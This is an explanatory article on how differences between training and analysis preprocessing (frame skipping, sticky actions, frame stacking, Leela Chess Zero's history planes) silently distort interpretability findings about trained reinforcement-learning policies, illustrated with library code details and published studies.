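# Mismatched observation pipelines between training and analysis in deep reinforcement learning

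## What a policy is shown in training and what an analyst rebuilds

A mismatched observation pipeline is an error in the analysis of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The analysis code prepares the network's inputs differently from the training code, often without triggering an error message, so the researcher measures how the network responds to inputs it never received in training.

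In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy learns by trial and error which actions to choose. The environment, a second program, carries out each action and returns an observation and a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The environment can be a robot simulator or a chess game. Much of the field's best-known work used Atari 2600 games running in an emulator, and Pong, with two paddles and a ball, is among the simplest.

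An observation pipeline processes the Pong screen before it reaches the network. This chain of steps turns the raw state of the environment into the array of numbers that the network receives. Programmers mostly build the pipeline from wrappers, which are pieces of code around an environment that change its observations, actions, rewards or episode boundaries. A wrapped environment is called through the same functions as an unwrapped one, so wrappers are easy to add and to forget.

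### One Pong observation, from emulator to network

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. Stable Baselines3, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning, publishes one for Pong. The card of Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4* lists ten million training steps on eight parallel copies of the game, using PPO, a common training algorithm. Three of its settings seem to concern the input: a wrapper named AtariWrapper, a frame stack of 4, and "normalize" set to False. The steps behind the first of these are in Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*. With the stacking and scaling that follow, the full chain runs in this order:

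1. Skip. The wrapper applies the chosen action for four emulator frames (an emulator frame is one screen update of the game) and keeps the last two screens. One decision of the policy, an agent step, therefore covers four emulator frames.
2. Pool. For each pixel and colour channel, it takes the larger of the two remaining values.
3. Grey. It converts the colours to a single brightness value per pixel.
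4. Resize. It shrinks the image from 160 by 210 pixels to 84 by 84.
5. Stack. A separate wrapper joins the latest four processed frames into one array, since a single still frame does not show which way the ball is moving.
6. Scale. The policy's own code divides the brightness values, whole numbers from 0 to 255, by 255, so that the first layer receives numbers between 0 and 1.

Between stacking and scaling, the library also moves the four frames to the front of the array, giving a shape of (4, 84, 84). AtariWrapper performs the first four steps, another wrapper stacks the frames, and the policy scales the pixel values. The "normalize: False" setting on the card turns off rescaling by running means and variances, which is separate from the policy's scaling, so an analyst would be wrong to read it as "this network takes raw pixels".

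Other Atari pipelines differ. Gymnasium, the library that provides the standard interface for environments, has a preprocessing wrapper that reads grey screens from the emulator and then pools them, which swaps steps 2 and 3. It leaves stacking to another wrapper, and its scaling option is off by default. The Pong example in coax's *Atari 2600* stacks three frames instead of four. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) halved the resolution, cropped the playing field to 80 by 80, and fed frames one at a time to a network with internal memory. Each pipeline is fine for the network that learned with it, but "standard Atari preprocessing" in a methods section does not identify a single pipeline.

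### The interpretability run

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally and which parts of its input matter. Two of their tools are used repeatedly in work on game-playing agents.

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the state from the network's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives logistic regression as the usual choice. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for Atari in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They froze a network's weights, read the true positions of objects from the game's 128 bytes of memory, and trained a linear classifier on 35,000 frames to recover each variable from the activations. Pong had six such variables, including the ball's coordinates. High accuracy on held-out frames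 counts as evidence that the network represents the variable in a form a linear readout can use.

An attribution is a score for each part of the input that says how much it affected the output. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch of the current frame around pixel $(i,j)$, ran the network again, and computed

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the original input, $I'$ the blurred one, and $\pi_u$ the policy's raw scores for the available actions. Repeating this across the screen gives a heat map. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, and as the ball approached, the map lit up around the agent's own paddle and hardly at all around the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to a deterministic opponent. That is a substantive claim about what a policy learned, and it rests on the arrays that went into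 the network.

The analyst typically loads a checkpoint, creates an environment, lets the policy play to collect observations, passes these through the network while recording activations, and fits a probe or draws a map. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) follows roughly this pattern, with Stable Baselines3 agents, 1,000 Atari episodes and stacked 84-by-84 frames. *ReShap* (2026) does too, and uses the same library's wrappers for its Atari games. Both then compute SHAP values, a form of attribution that divides the credit for a decision among the input features.

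The analyst rebuilds the pipeline by hand in the second step, when making an environment. According to Stable Baselines3's *On saving and loading*, a checkpoint file holds the weights, the algorithm's parameters, the library version, some system information, and the observation space, which describes the shape, number type and bounds of the array the network expects. The file does not hold the procedure that makes the array. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.base_class* lists both the environment and the normalization wrapper among the things to leave out when saving.

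Stable Baselines3's *ppo-PongNoFrameskip-v4* repository, for example, stores the checkpoint of its published Pong agent as a 20.4-megabyte archive and the configuration as a separate 428-byte file. A third file, for environment options, is three bytes long, so it can hold little more than a pair of empty braces. Someone who downloads only the archive gets a working network but no instructions for preparing its input. The configuration file adds the name AtariWrapper, but the skip length and image size are still defaults that depend on the installed version of the library.

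An analyst can rebuild the observation pipeline in as little as two lines of code. The script on Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4* calls one function that makes and wraps the game, then a second that stacks four frames. Both calls must match the training run, and default settings are an unreliable guide to what that run used. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, the evaluation code turns debugging overlays off by default, but the function that builds the wrappers turns them on. The released data came from runs with overlays off, so an analyst who calls the building function directly and accepts its default gets overlays that were absent from those runs.

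Saving activations while the policy acts removes part of the problem. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of agents that play a game with hidden rules, trained its analysis model on hidden states saved from the frozen policy's episodes. Nobody had to reconstruct the inputs afterwards, and the saved activations are the ones that produced the recorded actions. But the episodes were run after training, so their environment still had to match the training environment.

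### The error, defined

Write $s$ for the raw state of the environment, including the few recent frames that the pipeline reads. Let $p$ be the training pipeline, $q$ the pipeline in the analysis, and $f$ the network. Training adjusts $f$ so that actions chosen from $f(p(s))$ earn reward. The analysis studies $f(q(s))$ and the activations along the way, for some set $D$ of states. A mismatch exists when

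$$p(s) \neq q(s) \quad \text{for at least one } s \in D.$$

The finding applies to the trained policy only on the states in $D$ where $p$ and $q$ agree. On the other states, it still correctly describes the activations the network produces when given $q(s)$. But training did not optimize $f$ for those inputs, and the policy never computed those activations while playing the game.

Exact equality is a strict standard, since two resizing routines may differ by one grey level in a few pixels and barely change the activations. But showing that a difference is harmless requires computing $f(p(s))$ and comparing the activations, so an analyst who has lost the training pipeline $p$ can only guess that it is.

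A mismatch can also produce an input that looks normal, because $q(s)$ is sometimes close to $p(s')$ for some other state $s'$. For example, if the stacked frames are further apart in time than they were in training, the array may look like an ordinary one in which the ball moves faster. The network then receives an input similar to its training inputs, but the labels that the analyst read from the game's memory describe $s$ rather than the state the input depicts.

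### Loud errors and silent ones

Some mistakes stop the program. If an analyst forgets to stack frames and passes one to a network that takes four, Stable Baselines3 raises an error that lists the received and expected shapes. A wrong number type can also stop the program. An analyst who wants one layer's activations may skip the library's prediction function and pass the 8-bit image directly to the first convolutional layer, whose weights are floating-point numbers. PyTorch, on which Stable Baselines3 is built, then raises an error because the types don't match.

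Converting the image to floating point, the obvious repair for the second failure, removes the error message but leaves a silent mismatch, because the skipped function also scaled the pixel values. The image now has the right shape and type, but every nonzero value is 255 times too large, so the layer receives values up to 255 when it was trained on values up to 1.

Skipping frames twice is another mismatch that can raise no error, at least in some libraries. Many Atari environments already repeat each action internally, so adding a skipping wrapper multiplies the number of repeats. Gymnasium's wrapper checks for this and raises an error. Stable Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* page warns users to use only the versions of the games without built-in skipping, but the wrapper's code doesn't check for it. Comparing observation spaces, as Stable Baselines3 does when a user attaches a new environment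 to a loaded model, would not catch the mistake either, because skip length doesn't change the shape, type or bounds of the arrays a game returns.

Such mismatches belong to a broader category that software researchers call silent bugs, which *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines as wrong computation or behaviour "without apparent symptoms like crash, hang, or an error message". In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) measured how often such faults go unnoticed during training by corrupting the data passed between environment and training algorithm in controlled ways. Their software rejected messages with the wrong structure, and both injected faults of that kind raised errors within ten seconds. It accepted observations that were stale, zeroed, swapped or rounded. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task,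 a preset threshold on the learning curve caught 1 of 21 faults when up to 10% of the values were wrong, and only 9 when every value was. All three runs in which every observation was one step out of date still passed that threshold.

Those rates do not carry over to interpretability work. Gou and Lu's networks were still learning and could adapt to a corrupted input, which a frozen checkpoint cannot do. Their tasks also used short lists of numbers instead of images. A frozen policy may well play visibly worse under the same fault. Still, their results are a good reason to doubt the usual assumption that an agent's inputs must be right if it scores well.

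### A different pipeline or different states

An analysis can also differ from training in the set $D$ itself. This is separate from a difference in processing, and it can be legitimate. Anand and colleagues collected frames with an agent that acted at random and with a trained PPO agent that took a random action 20% of the time. The two agents reach different situations, but any given situation is processed the same way.

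Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately analysed agents on a shared set of states instead of each agent's own. For each game, they drew 50 labelled inputs from trained and untrained agents of one algorithm and reused them for agents of four algorithms at every stage of training, so any change in the attributions had to come from the weights. On Breakout, they compared the results with those from freshly collected inputs. The overall pattern held, but for two of the four algorithms the size of the scores for the ball and bricks differed at some points in training.

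Several wrappers act only on $D$. By default, the Stable Baselines3 Atari wrapper starts each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, and presses fire after a reset in games that have a fire button. It can also be set to randomly repeat the previous action in place of the chosen one (sticky actions). None of these changes the observation that the pipeline produces from a given stretch of play. Frame skip changes both that observation and $D$, because it alters the spacing of the frames in the stack and how often the policy can act, which changes how the game unfolds.

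If the policy plays on $q(s)$ in a live run, wrong inputs lead to different actions, which lead to different states, so a mistake in pixel scaling also changes which parts of the game the analyst observes. To separate the error in the inputs from the change in states, the analyst has to hold the states fixed by recording the raw frames once and passing the same frames through both pipelines, then compare the resulting arrays.

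## Frame skipping and repeated actions

Frame skip determines how much game time passes between two observations, and sticky actions determine how reliably the chosen action takes effect in that time. Both can be set in an Atari environment or in a wrapper around it, so an analyst can apply them twice, or leave them out, without changing the shape of the network's input.

### One agent step, frame by frame

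An Atari game updates its screen 60 times a second. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) lists 4 and 5 as common frame skips. With a skip of 4, the policy makes 15 decisions a second. Skipping frames makes learning easier and the program faster.

During one agent step, the skipping wrapper in Stable Baselines3 adds up the rewards from the four repeats and stores the screens from the third and fourth for pooling. If the episode ends partway through, the loop stops early and the stored screens may be left over from the previous agent step. This last observation matters to an analyst who pairs it with labels read from the game's memory, despite a code comment to the contrary, because the image and the labels then come from different moments.

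The pooling step, called max-pooling, takes the maximum over two consecutive frames to restore objects that appear in only one of them. Many of the console's games draw some objects only on alternate frames, as the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explain. Players in the 1970s didn't notice because the phosphor in their televisions kept glowing between frames. In both Stable Baselines3 and Gymnasium, setting the wrapper's skip to 1 also turns off the pooling, so an analyst who does this for finer time resolution brings back the flicker.

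Sticky actions have a different purpose. The emulator is deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. To discourage this, Machado and colleagues made the environment unreliable. If the agent chooses action $a$, the action that the game executes at emulator frame $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

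The draw happens at every emulator frame, including the skipped ones. Once the new action is executed, it becomes the previous action, so further repeats make no difference. With $\varsigma = 0.25$ and a skip of 4, a newly chosen action controls all four frames 75% of the time. It starts one frame late about 19% of the time, and about 0.4% of the time (1 in 256) it has no effect during the agent step.

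### What the environment names imply

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which agents use to play these games. According to the foundation's *Environments*, ALE has registered only two kinds of Atari environment name since version 0.11, NoFrameskip-v4 (the most popular) and ALE v5 (which follows the recommendations of Machado and colleagues). The *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, also from the foundation, describes a third option, a faster interface that runs many games at once and has its own defaults.

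| Environment | Frame skip | Sticky-action probability | Max-pooling built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PongNoFrameskip-v4` | 1 | 0 | no |
| `ALE/Pong-v5` | 4 | 0.25 | no |
| ALE vector environment | 4 | 0 | yes |
| `Pong-v4` (older name) | random, 2 to 4 | 0 | no |

Changing the name from NoFrameskip-v4 to ALE v5 therefore changes both the frame skip and the repeat probability. An analyst can undo this by setting them to 1 and 0, respectively, when creating the v5 environment. Documentation is not always reliable for finding the settings an older run used. An earlier Farama Foundation page lists a frame skip of 5 for `ALE/Amidar-v5`, whereas the current page lists 4 for v5 names.

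### Skipping twice

The loop in Stable Baselines3 calls the environment four times per agent step, which skips the intended four emulator frames only if each call advances the game by one. In `ALE/Pong-v5`, each call advances it by four, so one agent step covers 16 emulator frames and the policy makes fewer than four decisions a second instead of 15. The idle actions at the start of an episode go straight to the environment, so each of them also lasts four frames instead of one. There can be up to 30 of them, which take up to 120 emulator frames, or two seconds of play instead of half a second.

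Gymnasium's wrapper raises an error if it is set to skip frames and the innermost environment's skip setting is anything other than 1. This check ignores any wrappers in between, so it would miss a skip that one of them had added. Stable Baselines3 only warns, in its documentation, that its wrapper is meant for the NoFrameskip-v4 environment names.

Suppose a ball moves 2 pixels per emulator frame on the raw screen, and the policy was trained with max-pooling and a frame skip of 4, applied once. The table shows how the ball would appear under different analysis pipelines.

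| Analysis pipeline | Emulator frames per agent step | Ball movement between stacked frames | Distance between the two pooled ball positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip of 4 in the wrapper only (as in training) | 4 | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Skip of 4 in both places | 16 | 32 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Skip of 4 in the environment only | 4 | 8 pixels | no pooling |
| No skip | 1 | 2 pixels | no pooling |

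The last column depends on which screens the wrapper stores. With a single skip, the wrapper pools emulator frames 3 and 4. With a double skip, it pools the screens from its third and fourth calls, which are emulator frames 12 and 16. If the ball is 2 pixels wide, the correct image shows one smear 4 pixels wide, while the double-skip image shows two balls with a 6-pixel gap between them, a pattern that never appeared in the network's training images.

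The double skip also defeats the purpose of pooling. The correct pipeline keeps an object that the game draws only on odd-numbered frames, because the object appears in frame 3. The double skip pools frames 12 and 16, and all the frames it pools at later steps are also even-numbered, so the object never appears in the input. A skip in the environment alone has the same effect, because the environment then returns only every fourth frame.

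What a velocity probe reports depends on how the analyst fitted it. Suppose the analyst fits it on activations from the correct pipeline, with labels in pixels per emulator frame. The probe then learns to associate a gap of 8 pixels with a speed of 2. If its output scales with the gap, it reports

$$\hat v = v \cdot \frac{k_{\text{analysis}}}{k_{\text{training}}},$$

where $v$ is the true speed and each $k$ is the total number of emulator frames per agent step. For this ball, it reports 8 under the double skip and 0.5 with no skip. These figures assume that the network extrapolates smoothly, which it may not do. A stack of four frames under the double skip covers 96 pixels of travel on a screen 160 pixels wide, so the ball will often bounce partway and the gap will no longer measure its speed.

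If the analyst instead fits and tests the probe under the double skip, the probe can learn to map a gap of 32 pixels to the correct speed of 2. The mistake is then harder to notice, because the test accuracy may be high. But accuracy on these inputs doesn't show that the policy tracks speed when it plays normally.

### Sticky actions in only one of the two runs

Sticky actions change which states the policy reaches but don't affect how the pipeline processes them. A policy trained in a deterministic game may depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a single late action can lead it to an unfamiliar state.

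Machado and colleagues reproduce a test of this by Hausknecht and Stone (2015) on 61 Atari games. An agent that had memorized action sequences in the deterministic game performed much worse when the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action, while the performance of an agent trained with random perturbations hardly changed. An evolutionary algorithm produced both agents, so the size of the drop may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning, but any policy that relies on exact timing is vulnerable to the same problem. The overfitted Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied could have such a policy. If they had switched on sticky actions, their heat maps might have come from rallies that the agent had rarely or never played in training.

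The opposite mismatch can make sensible behaviour look pointless. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. Machado and colleagues point out that, under sticky actions, an agent can switch to doing nothing before it lands on the edge, so that its last jump is unlikely to repeat and carry it off the pyramid. An analyst who runs such a policy without sticky actions would see it pause for no visible reason.

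Sticky actions also weaken the link between the chosen action and the next frame. A typical log contains the action the policy chose, which may differ from the one the game executed. This matters most when an analyst alters an activation, sees the policy choose a different action, and compares the next frames of the altered and unaltered runs. In `ALE/Pong-v5`, a new action starts late a quarter of the time, so the difference between the frames reflects both the intervention and chance unless both runs use the same random draws. The Stable Baselines3 wrapper adds no sticky actions by default, but it does not disable those built into the environment.

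### Policies tested at a time step they did not train on

Robotics provides the clearest measurements of how a fixed policy performs at the wrong rate. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The models had trained at 20 decisions per second (20 Hz). For the eight models tested on every task suite, success fell from 93% at 20 Hz to 15% at 5 Hz.

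Part of the reason is that each command acted for longer. In one replayed sequence of eight commands, the arm's hand travelled 17.4 cm at 5 Hz, compared with 4.8 cm at 20 Hz. The models also went longer without new images. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, carries out eight commands between images, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. At the slower rate, its success fell to 10% of normal. Giving it four times as much simulated time raised this to 21%, but restoring the usual interval between images raised it to 80%. A double frame skip in Atari likewise makes each action last longer and delays the next observation.

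The models differed a lot, however. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 80% of episodes at every tested rate from 10 to 100 Hz. These models also learn from demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

An unfamiliar time step can worsen a policy's behaviour or improve it, as two studies of reinforcement learning for wheeled robots show. *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) tested a policy trained with 20 new images a second on only 4, 2 or 1. The robot followed its target path and speed less well as the rate fell. In *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024), policies steering a simulated robot did noticeably better at 50 Hz than at the standard 5 Hz. The paper attributes this to more frequent corrections,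 which let the robot recover from skidding.

The strongest evidence for a small effect comes from Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They trained policies to control systems described by differential equations, then tested them at five time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05, a hundredfold range. In the first system, a standard control problem with an added nonlinear disturbance, the best policy's normalized cost under worst-case conditions rose only from 0.434 to 0.445. They attribute this change mainly to how they calculated the final cost. In the second system, a 200-dimensional oscillator, the effect varied more. At the coarsest step, the cost of one policy trained without worst-case protection about doubled under worst-case conditions but stayed almost the same under randomly drawn ones.

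This result probably has little bearing on Atari, because the input was different. Veeravalli and colleagues' policies received the time and the current state of the system, and changing the time step doesn't change how a given state is represented in that input. An Atari policy has to infer motion from stacked frames, and the frame skip sets the spacing between them, so a different skip changes the input even when the game is in the same state.

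### Agents retrained at each time step

A larger body of work trains a new agent for each time-step length. These studies show which lengths are good for learning, but not what happens to an existing network when the length changes.

In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), agents that read the game's memory instead of its screen did slightly worse on Breakout with a skip of 8 than with 4, and the paper calls a skip of 30 disastrous. On Seaquest, one of the networks scored about the same with skips of 8 and 30. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that two simulated walking robots learned best with no action repeat. Machado and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action, separately with and without sticky actions. It scored 3,123 on Asterix with them and 3,501 without. A DQN trained in one setting and run in the other could do much worse.

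Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, explain why very short time steps can prevent this kind of learning. Let $V(s)$ be the expected future reward from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected future reward after taking action $a$ there. If each action lasts only for a time $\delta t$, then

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(\delta t).$$

The difference in value between a good action and a bad one shrinks with the time step, until it is smaller than the errors in the network's estimates. This makes it hard for an agent to learn which action is best. A network trained with frame skipping and then run without it has already learned its values, but its inputs now differ from those it was trained on.

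Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the cost of a double skip. They define a task's "price of inertia" as the most an agent can lose by repeating an action once more than it wanted to:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\right],$$

where $a^2$ means taking action $a$ twice and $Q^*$ assumes the best possible play afterwards. The price is low in games that change slowly, and earlier work that they cite found agents that learned well on some Atari games with skips as long as 180 frames. But a trained policy under a double skip doesn't play as well as possible after each repetition. It chooses its next action from a distorted stack of frames, a cost that the price of inertia leaves out.

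A brief literature search found no study that ran a trained Atari policy at a frame skip other than the one it was trained with, so the size of the effect in these games is unknown. A researcher could measure it with little compute by running the published Pong agent from Stable Baselines3 with total skips of 1, 4 and 16, both in live play and on one fixed set of recorded frames.

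## Frame stacking and missing history

Frame skip sets how much time separates the frames in a stack. The code that builds the stack also has to order the frames and fill the slots that are still empty when an episode begins. Libraries do both differently, but the resulting arrays often have the same shape. Chess networks that take earlier board positions as input have a similar problem more often, because people frequently analyse a position without the moves that led to it.

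### Building, updating and clearing a stack

Let $x_t$ be the processed frame at agent step $t$. With a frame stack of 4, the network receives

$$o_t = (x_{t-3},\; x_{t-2},\; x_{t-1},\; x_t).$$

At the next agent step, the oldest frame drops out, the other three move along one slot, and the new frame goes in last. Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.stacked_observations* does this by rotating one array and overwriting its last slot. Gymnasium keeps the frames in a fixed-length queue and joins them into a new array each time. coax returns the frames as a tuple, so their order after joining depends on the code the user writes to join them.

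At the start of an episode there is only one frame. Stable Baselines3 sets the whole array to zero and writes that frame into the last slot. Gymnasium by default repeats the first frame in every slot, though users can choose zeros or supply their own padding. The two rules give different inputs for three agent steps:

| Agent steps since reset | Stable Baselines3 | Gymnasium (default) |
|---|---|---|
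| 0 | 0, 0, 0, $x_0$ | $x_0$, $x_0$, $x_0$, $x_0$ |
| 1 | 0, 0, $x_0$, $x_1$ | $x_0$, $x_0$, $x_0$, $x_1$ |
| 2 | 0, $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_0$, $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$ |
| 3 | $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |

An analyst who stacks with one library when the training run used the other gets three wrong observations per episode. In an episode of 1,000 agent steps, that is 0.3% of the data, probably too little to affect a probe's accuracy or an average heat map.

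### Analyses that use only reset states

Some analyses use only the first observation of each episode. Researchers may reset a game with many different seeds to get independent samples quickly, or place the objects by hand and start a new stack from there for more control. Every such sample has one real frame and three slots of padding, so if the padding rule is wrong, three quarters of the input is wrong in every sample.

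The random idle actions at the start of a Stable Baselines3 Atari episode don't fill the frame stack, because they happen inside the game's reset and the stacking wrapper receives only the frame that follows them. Even with the correct padding rule, the first stack of each episode contains no visible movement, so it can't be used to test whether a policy tracks the ball's velocity. Recording from the fourth observation onwards excludes padded stacks, although the policy will have chosen its first three actions from them.

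Zeros can also be mistaken for real data. In CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, an observation consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Four zeros therefore describe a real state, with the cart centred, the pole upright and nothing moving. In an example from Gymnasium's documentation that stacks three observations, zero padding makes the pole appear to stand upright for two steps and then tilt by 0.028 radians. The default rule makes the pole appear to have been tilted and motionless all along, except that the velocity entries are not zero.

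Stable Baselines3's frame-stacking code overwrites one array at each reset and returns that same array, whereas Gymnasium returns a copy. If someone appends the results of 1,000 consecutive resets to a list without copying them, the list will hold 1,000 references to the same array, which contains only the last result.

### Wrong stacks with the right shape

In this example, the ball from the previous section moves 8 pixels between stacked frames and was at horizontal positions 40, 48, 56 and 64 in the last four. The last row of the table shows the first observation of a new episode, after the previous episode ended with the ball near the right edge.

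| Error | Ball position in slots 1 to 4 | Motion in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 48, 56, 64 | at 64, moving right |
| Reversed order | 64, 56, 48, 40 | at 40, moving left |
| Newest frame in every slot | 64, 64, 64, 64 | at 64, not moving |
| Stack not cleared | 136, 144, 152, 64 | jumps 88 pixels to the left |

In Pong, reversing the order of the stacked frames reverses the ball's apparent velocity and puts the ball where it was three agent steps earlier. A ball approaching the agent's paddle then appears to be moving away from it. The reversed stack is still an ordinary Pong input, so the array doesn't look wrong. This mistake is easy to make when moving code between projects, because some put the newest frame first.

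An analyst who has saved only single screenshots may be tempted to copy one frame into all four slots of the network's input. How unusual the resulting stack is for the policy depends on the padding rule used in training. With Gymnasium's default, the policy received a stack of identical frames at every reset. Stable Baselines3 pads with zeros instead, so a policy trained that way received identical frames only when the screen stayed the same for four agent steps. Neither policy is likely to have seen many stacks in which the ball stays still in the middle of a rally.

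A stack that carries over from the previous episode usually comes from the analyst's own code, such as a sliding window over a file of consecutive frames. With a stack of 4, three windows per episode mix frames from two episodes. The libraries clear their stacks between episodes, but the timing has to match the environment's restart. When several games run in parallel, Gymnasium 1.1 can restart a finished game on the same step, restart it on the next step, or leave it finished. Stable Baselines3 is written for same-step restarts, where the frame that arrives with the end-of-episode signal already belongs to the new episode. With games that restart a step later, it would clear the stack and then add the old episode's final frame, which would stay there for three more steps.

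Colour images add another source of error. For CarRacing, a driving game with 96-by-96 colour images, Gymnasium stacks the frames along a new axis and returns an array of shape (4, 96, 96, 3). Stable Baselines3 merges them into the colour axis, which gives (96, 96, 12), with the red, green and blue of the oldest frame first. On the Stable Baselines3 issue tracker, fracapuano (2025) suggested adding an option to Gymnasium to merge the frames the same way, but then had doubts about the idea. For now, anyone who converts the first layout to the second has to keep each frame's three colours together. Grouping the channels by colour instead (four reds, four greens, four blues) produces the same shape but puts 10 of the 12 channels in the wrong place. Reshaping without reordering the axes also produces the right shape, but squeezes the entire oldest frame into the top 24 rows. Someone looking at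 the image would notice the second mistake, but probably not the first.

### Leela's eight board positions

The best-documented case of missing history comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a tree search with a neural network that estimates who will win and outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move. *UniMaia* (2026), which builds on Leela's networks, describes their input as 112 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid. The first 104 hold eight board positions, ordered from the current one to the oldest, the reverse of the usual order in Atari stacks. Each position has 13 planes, of which 12 mark the pieces by type and side and one marks repeated positions. The planes for the seven earlier positions are called the history planes. The last eight of the 112 planes cover castling rights, the side to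 move and similar information.

Even when the full game is available, the history can be encoded incorrectly. In *A0 subtlety* (2019), a thread on a chess-programming forum, programmers discussed whether AlphaZero's input shows earlier positions from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is now or the player whose turn it was then. Under the second reading, every other board is turned around relative to the current one.

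More often, the earlier positions are missing. Chess players share positions in FEN, a one-line text format that records the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and move counters, but no earlier positions. Anyone who gives Leela a FEN has to invent seven earlier positions or leave their planes blank. In an ordinary game, history planes are blank only during the first seven half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), so a network trained on such games learns to associate blank planes with the opening. Those games contain no middlegame positions with blank history. Copying the current position into the history planes also produces an input that doesn't occur in ordinary games, because every move changes the board.

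The network uses history even though the rules of chess make earlier positions irrelevant except for draws by repetition. A user in *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, a 2025 thread started by Richard Hoffmann, quotes an explanation from David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo. The moves in the training games come from a search that is much stronger than the network alone, so they carry information about what the search preferred. Wu imagines a corridor with a lever at each end, one good and one bad. A network that can't tell which lever is good has no basis for choosing a direction. But if a strong search chose to step left on the last move, another step left is more likely to be right.

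### Cooke's test

Tristrom Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, measured how missing history changed one move. Cooke had written Python code to explore the Jerome Gambit, a dubious opening in which White gives up a bishop and a knight early on. In a game run with this code, Leela played White against another engine, Houdini, and pushed a pawn to d5 on move 10. This let Black's bishop go to b4, pin the white queen against the king and win the queen. In Arena, a graphical chess program, the same network with the same settings castled instead.

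The difference was in the history planes. Arena supplied the moves of the game, while Cooke's code supplied only the current position. Cooke confirmed this by setting up the position in Arena without the moves, which changed the policy there too.

Cooke then compared how much probability the network gave to the bishop move after White's mistake, with and without history, for three different ninth moves by Black:

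| Black's ninth move | Defends b4? | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | yes | 19.3% | 0.31% |
| Pawn to a5 | yes | 18.4% | 0.74% |
| Knight to g6 | no | 0.06% | 0.12% |

History made the bishop move about 62 times as likely in the first line (Cooke says 100) and about 25 times as likely in the second. The move works only if another black piece or pawn defends b4, because otherwise the queen can take the bishop without being recaptured. According to Cooke, the move becomes more likely because the network uses the history planes to find squares that a player has recently defended, and raises the probability of moves to those squares. The third line is a control, which shows that filling the history planes does not by itself make the bishop move more likely.

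These three positions come from one strange opening, and Cooke chose the opening position because Leela had already blundered there. They show that the effect can be huge, but not how often this happens. Another forum member, Chris Whittington, reported quickly confirming the result.

A user called Deep Blender objected that the comparison was unfair because Leela had always trained with history. Deep Blender likened it to training someone to navigate with a map and a compass and then removing the compass, and said a fair test would train a second network without history. This is a good objection if the question is whether a chess network needs history. But an analyst with a fixed checkpoint creates the same mismatch by leaving the history planes blank. Someone who looked for the pin in the network's activations this way could easily conclude that Leela had never learned it, even though the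 same weights gave the tactic almost a fifth of the probability when the input included the earlier moves.

### Filling the empty planes

Two months before Cooke's post, so-much-meta had proposed to Leela's developers, in *Copy/repeat history planes*, that any empty history planes be filled with copies of the oldest available position. The contributor had found that evaluations were worse without history and reported a clear improvement on a set of tactical test positions.

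The main risk was at the normal starting position, where the network normally received blank planes. Copying there lowered the policy's probability of opening with the king's pawn (e4) from 44.5% to 35.8% and raised that of the queen's pawn (d4) from 21.4% to 29.5%. After a search of 800 nodes, however, e4 was still the first choice, and White's estimated winning chances differed by only 0.01 percentage points. An analyst who checked only the chosen move or the evaluation would have missed the change in policy. The proposal remained an experiment, pending a consistent approach across the project's two engines.

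The current engine treats the starting position separately, as so-much-meta had suggested it might. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the HistoryFill setting controls when the engine makes up missing positions. By default it does so for a FEN other than the standard starting position, and users can change this to always or never.

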